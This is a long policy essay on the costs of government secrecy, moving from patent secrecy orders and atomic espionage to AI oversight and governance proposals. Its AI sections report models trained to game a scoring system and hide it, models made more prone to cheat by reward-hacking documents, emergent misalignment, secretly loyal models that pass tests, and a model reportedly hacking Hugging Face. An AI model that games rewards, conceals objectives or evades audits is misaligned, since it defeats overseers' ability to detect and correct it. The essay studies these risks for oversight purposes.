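Most arguments about secrecy rely on single cases, such as the fission papers or Szilard's petition. Patent records allow a broader test, because the US government has ordered inventors to keep thousands of inventions secret and later lifted the secrecy on most of them.

### Patents in the Second World War

From July 1940, the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 applications, under a wartime forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act. In the peak years, the orders covered 61% of the radar inventions that eventually received patents and 71% of the cryptographic ones. Officials cancelled almost all the orders on 30 November 1945.

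In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden release to estimate the effects of the secrecy. He traced 6,353 secret applications that had become patents by 1979, excluding those from the atomic bomb project. He measured how much later work built on each invention by counting how often newer patents cited it.

Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading. Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He measured the gap in citations between secret and ordinary patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the gap was worse for earlier filings.

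Longer secrecy probably reduced later citations of patents by inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left alone showed no such pattern, so the difference probably reflects secrecy rather than the sensitive nature of the technology. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years after the secret ones. People did eventually use the secret ideas, but an early round of improvements seems never to have happened.

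Secrecy also drove firms out of the affected fields. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a firm with almost no secret applications, allowing for their pre-war records. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the difference was 67 points. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks many changed their research, because if firms had only switched to trade secrets, the drop in patenting should have been largest among large firms.

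His evidence on commercial use comes from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. About a tenth of the new chemical terms in ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. Other companies may have sold products that served the same purpose, so the harm to customers is unknown.

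Gross tested whether the orders had worked by tracking words that were new to patents when they appeared in the titles of wartime applications. Words from secret titles suddenly became more common in other patents and in books from 1945, when the orders ended. This suggests that the orders had kept the technology out of print, although the government was also classifying its own work at the time, and word counts cannot show what spies had copied.

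Gross could not measure the total damage to American invention either. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, so the overall loss may have been small.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

A world war is an unusual time to study invention, but *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) covers a later period. It identifies 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret for a time under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

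Inventors can't cite a secret invention, so the researchers looked at the older patents that the secret inventions had built on. Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 have each led to two later inventions by 1986. That year, somebody publishes an improvement on the first antenna, while a secrecy order blocks publication of an improvement on the second. If inventors learn from published work, fewer of them should go on to develop the second antenna.

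The main comparison used 505 older patents cited by inventions that stayed secret for more than three years, and 1,244 similar patents cited by open inventions. The two groups had the same record of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. While the orders lasted, patents in the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations, a drop of 41% relative to an average of 3.31. The gap remained five years after the secret inventions became public. A different statistical method gave a drop of 29%.

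Two checks support the result. Orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, since the Patent Office then published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took almost two years. Citations from firms without defence contracts also fell, so the decline was not due only to defence firms learning to avoid the patent system.

The study has important limits. Officials did not choose the secret inventions at random, and the sample leaves out every invention that remained secret. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also could not separate the loss caused by the missing patent document from the loss caused by the inventor's silence at conferences and trade fairs. They cite separate research showing that inventors filed more patents after a patent library opened nearby, so the documents themselves probably matter.

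The 40% drop, usually treated as a cost, may also include some of the benefit of secrecy, because a secrecy order is meant to stop hostile engineers from building on the invention. The citation totals do not separate the improvements America lost from those its enemies lost.

### Klaus Fuchs

Secrecy can keep an idea out of libraries but fail to keep it from the most important rival. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. The British sent him to New York in 1943, and from 1944 he worked at Los Alamos on the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the bomb.

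Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, after becoming president. By then, Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on the project for more than three years. In 1946 Congress stopped almost all sharing of atomic secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, and Britain did not test its first bomb until 1952. Britain had also spent less on the work, so American secrecy explains only part of its delay.

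Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The following year, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet bomb, estimated that it saved the Soviets a year or two.

Other historians think nobody can give a reliable figure. For much of the time, a shortage of uranium held up the Soviet programme, and stolen documents could not fix that. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the programme, distrusted the intelligence and used it partly to check his own scientists, who repeated many of the measurements. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. That suggests they were not far behind when they copied the American one, although they had been learning from the stolen reports for years by then.

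These estimates also put a rough limit on what better secrecy could have achieved. If espionage saved the Soviet Union two years, keeping out every spy would have delayed its bomb by about two years. That delay might have been valuable, but it is far shorter than the 15 or 20 years General Groves expected the Soviets to need. He based his forecast partly on the belief that they could not find enough good uranium ore.

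Fuchs's case also supports tighter compartments, since the free discussion at Los Alamos helped him learn how the whole weapon worked, though it also helped his honest colleagues finish the weapon.

### The Moynihan Commission

A government that labels too much information secret may protect its real secrets less well. This was the main argument of a commission on government secrecy that Congress set up in the 1990s under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. In its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), the commission described secrecy as a kind of regulation whose content the public cannot know, so citizens cannot complain that it goes too far, as they can with a published rule on factory smoke.

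The commission thought officials had poor incentives. They had to consider the damage that disclosure might do, but not the cost of secrecy or the value of public debate. Few agencies rewarded anyone for releasing old files. As a result, officials no longer respected the system and routinely leaked secrets to win policy arguments. The commission concluded that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall."

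It proposed a law under which officials would have to show a need for secrecy and weigh it against the benefit of disclosure. Most secrets would expire after ten years unless the agency renewed them. Congress never passed such a law.

The commission estimated that officials made 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, cites an official count of 39,240 original decisions and more than 55 million derivative ones for the year to September 2016. An original decision makes information secret for the first time, and a derivative one carries that marking into another document. The 2016 figure includes emails and other electronic records that earlier counts mostly missed, so it does not prove that secrecy grew fifteenfold. Neither total measures how many of the decisions were unnecessary.

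The best recent figures concern the quality of the classification system. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that 1,661 officials could make original classification decisions. ISOO also examined nine of the guides that other staff use to decide what to classify, and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgement. Nine guides are a small sample, but they came from the Commerce and State departments and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so the faults were not confined to one office.

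The government does not seem to know what its secrecy system costs. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) could not tell whether spending had changed this much or agencies had counted it differently.

*The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Moynihan's later book on secrecy, objected to his gloomy picture, arguing that the secrecy system was already shrinking in some ways. A 1995 presidential order had led agencies to release about 400 million pages. This was real progress against the 1.5 billion classified pages more than 25 years old that Moynihan's commission had counted, but most of that backlog remained.

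### Discovery in AI

No one appears to have compared secret and open discoveries in AI as these economists did. Their percentages cannot be applied directly to AI.

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. If a company already keeps a training method secret, a government order to hide it does outsiders little further harm. Such an order would do more harm to a university group that was about to publish, or to engineers who could no longer take what they know to a new employer.

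AI research is also published sooner than patents are. The finding that secrecy orders of less than a year did no harm is not reassuring for AI, because those inventions would have been unpublished for most of that year anyway. AI researchers often post a paper within weeks of finishing it, and others start using the result at once. A one-year delay could therefore harm them more than it harmed the inventors of the 1980s.

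The harm from secrecy may also fall mainly on outsiders. Gross found no detectable loss of later citations for firms in the wartime research programme. These firms could ask permission to share secret inventions with people they needed. If the government ran frontier AI research as a secret project, the large companies inside it might keep most of the benefits of collaboration, but start-ups and universities without clearances would not.

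### Finding errors in AI models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some direct evidence on how access affects the search for flaws. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Then they asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

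In a small experiment, four teams looked for a hidden objective planted in a model. Three teams could study the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also tested only one flaw. Still, it suggests that outsiders who can only talk to a model may miss a serious problem. Companies could measure part of the harm from secrecy fairly inexpensively by repeating the experiment with more teams and giving each a different amount of information.

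Testers can have deep access to an AI system without the public having the same access. In 2025 OpenAI let the US government's civilian testing centre examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that the centre found two new flaws that an attacker could combine with an older type of attack to take control of the agent's session about half the time. The company fixed the flaws within one business day.

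Confidential testing can therefore work well when the tester finds the flaw and the company wants to fix it. Published assessments also let readers spot what the testers missed, but no one has measured how many errors readers caught in the centre's reports before it stopped publishing them.

### Safety research that outsiders can check

Outside researchers have discovered some important safety problems. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". They could find it because OpenAI let customers train their own versions of the model.

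OpenAI's researchers then studied the cause using access to the model's internal workings that the outsiders did not have. They identified patterns of activity linked to the bad behaviour and found that a little further training on good examples could largely reverse it. If the model had been secret, OpenAI could still have done this work, but the outsiders could not have discovered the problem, which the company had not reported.

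Some researchers fear that the most capable models will increasingly stay inside the companies. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use such models to speed up its own research while outsiders knew little about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that training a superhuman system in secret would leave its safety to a small group of insiders working in a hurry, without most of the world's experts to point out their mistakes. These are arguments about the future rather than measurements, but they fit the evidence from the auditing experiment.

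Publishing safety research carries a risk that Gross and the other economists did not have to consider, because AI models learn from published text. A paper on how testers detect deception may end up in a later model's training data and help it avoid detection. Anthropic researchers tested a related concern in 2025 by training models on invented documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Some of the models became more inclined to cheat, although ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour. For this reason, a laboratory could reasonably withhold its exact test cases, or publish such papers but keep them out of its own training data.

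## Who should decide how such a system is handled

In the United States, control over a powerful AI model is divided among the company that built it, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, mostly under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Who decides now

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The June order names nobody outside the executive branch |
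| Whether foreigners may use it | The commerce secretary | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Whether the military may buy it | The defence secretary | Courts, and Congress through the budget |
| When to release it | The company, sometimes after waiting for officials | States, to a limited extent |
| Whether somebody broke the law | The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Courts |

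States play a small role in releases. California can fine a large developer that releases a frontier model without publishing the safety information SB 53 requires, but it cannot stop the release.

The federal officials in the table do not share a policy. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the president's new task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

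### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the leaders of this task force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The members adopted a charter on 15 October that gives them 120 days, until about 12 February 2027.

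The task force cannot license or ban a model. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The members did not discuss new laws at their first meeting but commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers (NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). Under its charter, the task force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

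Michael is designing a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders have warned companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Early warnings could help every developer, but Anthropic may hesitate to tell Michael more than it must because he wrote the memo that called it a security risk.

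The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Prosecutors should notify this group, when it asks, before they open an investigation or bring charges in an AI case, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Such notice should prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. It also gives political appointees early warning of cases against companies that the president likes or dislikes.

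### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

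The voluntary accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

On 3 December officials and the companies set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

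- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet.

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, but judging the audit will be much harder, because the company chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's board. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

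### What Congress and the courts can see

Hickok notes that the June order on testing does not require unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it limits access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Two months later, Democrats were still asking for the testing framework (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

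Congress can do more than send letters. Committees can hold classified hearings and subpoena documents, but a subpoena usually needs the majority party's support. Democrats will therefore have much more power to get answers when they take control in January 2027.

Some Republicans want Congress to act too. On 15 September ten House members from both parties called for AI legislation. They objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting" by companies, and noted that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Trump had argued the day before that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

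Judges see even less than Congress, because they see only what somebody brings to court, and nobody sued over the delay to GPT-5.6.

### The fight over atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

Congress faced a similar choice after the Second World War. The army still ran the atomic bomb project under wartime powers, and the country needed a permanent arrangement. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It proposed a commission of nine part-time members, with an administrator to manage the daily work. Serving officers could hold these jobs, and people who broke the commission's security rules could go to prison for up to ten years.

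May planned a single day of hearings and added another only after scientists protested. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, but Szilard and many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos thought it would leave the army in charge of their research. They formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and went to Washington to teach senators and journalists some nuclear physics. Truman also turned against the bill, partly because he thought the commissioners would be too independent of the president.

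Senator Brien McMahon chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy. His scientific adviser was Edward Condon, who had resigned from Los Alamos over Groves's policy of compartmentalization. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill that proposed five full-time civilian commissioners and allowed much more freedom to publish basic research.

In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Senators then made McMahon's bill stricter. They gave the armed forces a liaison committee that could appeal against the commission's decisions, and they replaced a section on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

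The scientists got a civilian commission, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and a committee of scientists to advise it. Congress also created an 18-member committee from both houses, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". But the scientists lost on secrecy. The Act made atomic information secret from its creation, required FBI checks on people with access to it and allowed the death penalty for the most serious betrayals.

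Civilian control did not always produce independent oversight. The joint committee did much of its work in private, and under McMahon it pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Its former executive director, William Borden, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 because of this conflict of interest. The NSA has a similar conflict today, since it judges AI models and also wants to use them.

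The reformers of 1945 had advantages that AI researchers lack. The government had published the Smyth Report in August, so citizens knew roughly what the project was and could argue about who should run it without first suing for a description of the existing arrangement. The government also already owned the laboratories, whereas a law on AI has to deal with private companies and their shareholders.

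### Leaving it to the companies

A company's engineers know more about its models than anyone else, and its managers can act within hours. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 without waiting for an order. The White House accord largely leaves such decisions to companies and adds auditors.

But a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and voters cannot remove a chief executive who takes too many risks. Outside auditors help only a little, because the companies can limit the auditors' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes.

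Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a partial remedy in *Time* magazine in October 2024, although they disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how much to regulate it. They wanted companies to disclose important new abilities while a model is still in development, publish the goals and principles they train it to follow, and publish their arguments that it is safe. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers.

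A company could do all this without revealing its weights or the details of its training methods, so these proposals fit well with the security case for guarding weights. But disclosure only works if somebody can act on it. If a company announced that it was running a dangerous model internally, people could complain, but they would need a regulator or a court to stop it.

### Review by the executive branch

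The president can draw on the intelligence agencies, can act quickly and has to answer to voters. These are good reasons to let the executive branch restrict a model in an emergency. The Center for American Progress distrusts Trump but thinks Congress may need to give presidents a clear power to restrict models temporarily. It wants the law to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court, and it suggests Congress might be able to override the president's decision.

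The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a government review might change over time. An official might first ask a company to show that its model will not help anyone build a cyber weapon. A later official could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. If the review is secret, the public may never learn that the question has changed. The institute would rather keep testing voluntary, but Trump's promise of a voluntary system did not prevent the June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

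Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told the Associated Press that these decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Secret review also has a commercial cost. Hickok expects that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify the AI systems they use. The five senators warned that customers might choose Chinese models if they thought the US government could suddenly cut off American ones.

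### A single national project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the government would and should take over the last stage of building superintelligence. He thought that no start-up's chief executive should command such a system, and that a government has courts, elections and an established chain of command. Companies might still do much of the work, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon.

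In November of that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental work. It proposed multiyear government contracts and having suppliers give the project's orders the highest priority.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner overwhelming military power. China would have a motive for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. The Americans would be building an extremely powerful system in a hurry, so they might lose control of it. If they kept control, the few people who commanded it might no longer need anyone's consent to govern. Katzke and Futerman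 think both countries would prefer restraint if each could trust the other to hold back.

Their argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks China will race whatever America does, but it exposes a gap in Aschenbrenner's case. He relies on elections and courts to restrain the government, yet the project he describes would give the government a tool that might overpower both.

In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concluded that a single Western project to build such AI would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. Merging the American companies would end the race between them and might make it easier to protect the weights. But a large government project could alarm China and make the international race worse. It would also remove the rival companies whose models and claims people can compare.

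Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explained in 2025 how somebody might use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one leader, that protection would disappear. An insider could also train a model to behave normally in tests while remaining secretly loyal to that insider. A leader with sole access to the best model could use it to plan a coup or attack opponents' computers before anyone else could mount a defense.

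These are forecasts, and nobody is known to have attempted such a coup. But the remedies are sensible even if the chance of one is small. Several groups should have access to the most capable models, auditors should look for secret loyalties, and developers should train models to refuse help with a coup. A highly compartmentalised project would make shared access and auditing harder, because fewer people could compare what they saw.

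### Control through many small powers

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted "soft nationalization" of AI companies. They thought the companies would probably stay private, while the government gradually gained influence over how they operated through measures such as security rules, reporting duties, contracts and perhaps shares or board seats.

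The prediction has held up well. In 2026 officials used an export letter, a supply-chain risk designation, early access to models and a request to delay a release, all much less drastic than seizing a company. A government can also adjust or withdraw small measures as it learns more, without having to design a complete system in advance.

Nobody votes on these measures as a whole. Congress passed the export law and the procurement laws years apart and for other purposes, so a member who supported both did not thereby approve government control of AI. The measures also interfere with one another. Commerce restricted a model that the NSA was using, and the Pentagon blacklisted a company whose engineers were working at the NSA. A company that objects has to challenge each measure separately, as Anthropic did when it sued in two courts over the designation and got opposite rulings.

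### A regulator created by Congress

One of the more detailed proposals of 2026 comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he asks Congress to build an independent agency around the Commerce Department's testing centre and to give the government a narrow new power over dangerous models.

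The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If a serious and urgent threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to give written reasons within 30 days, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The government would have to prove the danger, and companies could go to court.

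The response would depend on the danger:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what attackers can do | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

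Under this scheme, officials might have told Anthropic in June to repair Fable 5 and monitor its users, without shutting out every foreigner. But the process would not necessarily have been faster. The real shutdown lasted 18 days, and Rasser's agency could keep an emergency order in force for up to 30 days before it had to publish a full written decision. The order could have been narrower, though, and somebody independent would have checked the evidence.

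Rasser would let the agency borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories, accredit competing outside evaluators and run a secure computing centre for classified tests. The agency could then give clearances to some experts who do not work for AI companies, and publish unclassified findings for everyone else. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA data scientist who lost his clearance in 2025, also called on a Lawfare podcast for independent evaluation and more input from people outside the companies and the government.

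Critics of regulation often worry that an industry will capture the agency that supervises it. Rasser answers that industry influence is already a problem. In his account, Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the treasury secretary, and officials settled the matter in private. To guard against capture, Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, and funding from Congress rather than fees.

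Fixed terms may protect the agency less than he hopes. In 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed their removal only for specified kinds of misconduct or neglect. An agency also needs far more people than the government now has for this work. Rasser says the testing centre has roughly 30 staff and cites an estimate that it would need about $84 million a year to do its job properly.

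Other proposals differ on who would be covered and who would write the rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator could then examine how a company runs its research, including its work on models it never releases. However, a small firm with an unusually dangerous model might escape regulation.

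OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre and a national law that would be based on state laws such as SB 53 and replace the states' rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups asked for stricter oversight, with binding government standards, independent audits of every advanced model, and the right for states to go further. OpenAI would find one set of rules easier to follow, but if Congress passed a weak law and barred states from strengthening it, companies would face less oversight than they do now.

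Members of Congress have also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address these problems.

### International control

If two countries can each build a dangerous model, neither can make itself safe by regulating only its own companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model and put large groups of AI chips under monitoring, so inspectors could check that nobody was secretly exceeding the limit.

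Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track improvements in training methods. As those methods improve, people could build more capable models without exceeding the limit. The treaty would therefore have to lower the limit repeatedly or restrict research on those methods. The proposal calls for restricting research, with the born secret doctrine as a precedent. These restrictions could make a great deal of ordinary AI research secret, although the treaty is meant to reduce the danger from secret projects.

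States may also refuse to sign an international agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because America would have kept its own bombs until the system was working.

Rasser suggests that allies start more modestly, by accepting one another's security reviews of AI models. They would then agree on common tests and, much later, coordinate their export controls. This would save companies from repeating the same review in each country, but it would not restrain China.

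### Comparing the proposals

The table rates the proposals on whether the people in charge would understand the models, whether voters and their representatives could find out what those people decided and change it, whether the people in charge could protect truly dangerous information, and whether the arrangement would stop a few people from using AI to seize power. The ratings are subjective judgements.

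| Proposal | Technical knowledge | Democratic accountability | Protection of real secrets | Resistance to seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | Strong | Weak | Uneven between companies | Moderate while several companies compete |
| Executive review | Good on cyber, weaker elsewhere | Weak while the rules are secret | Strong | Weak |
| Single national project | Strong if the best researchers join | Weak | Potentially strong, but one spy could take everything | Very weak |
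| Many small powers | Scattered among agencies | Weak | Uneven | Moderate at first, weaker as powers accumulate |
| Statutory regulator | Moderate, and strong with enough money and staff | Strong | Fairly strong if experts hold clearances | Fairly strong |
| International control | Moderate | Indirect, through national governments | Moderate, because foreign inspectors learn a good deal | Strong if inspections work |

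The regulator does best overall, mainly because it separates the people who build a model from those who judge it, and lets Congress and the courts examine both. Its rating for accountability depends on Congress requiring unclassified findings. Without them, the regulator would be little better than the secret review that exists now.

Letting the companies decide has an advantage on the last test, because several competing companies are harder for one person to control than a single national project. This protection would disappear if one company got far enough ahead of the others, or if a president could make them all obey.

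A regulator would not fully solve that problem either. It could inspect commercial models but have no authority over the versions that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run on classified networks, and a leader planning to seize power would probably turn to those versions first. Congress would have to give the regulator's cleared inspectors access to those networks and require them to report their findings to members of both parties.
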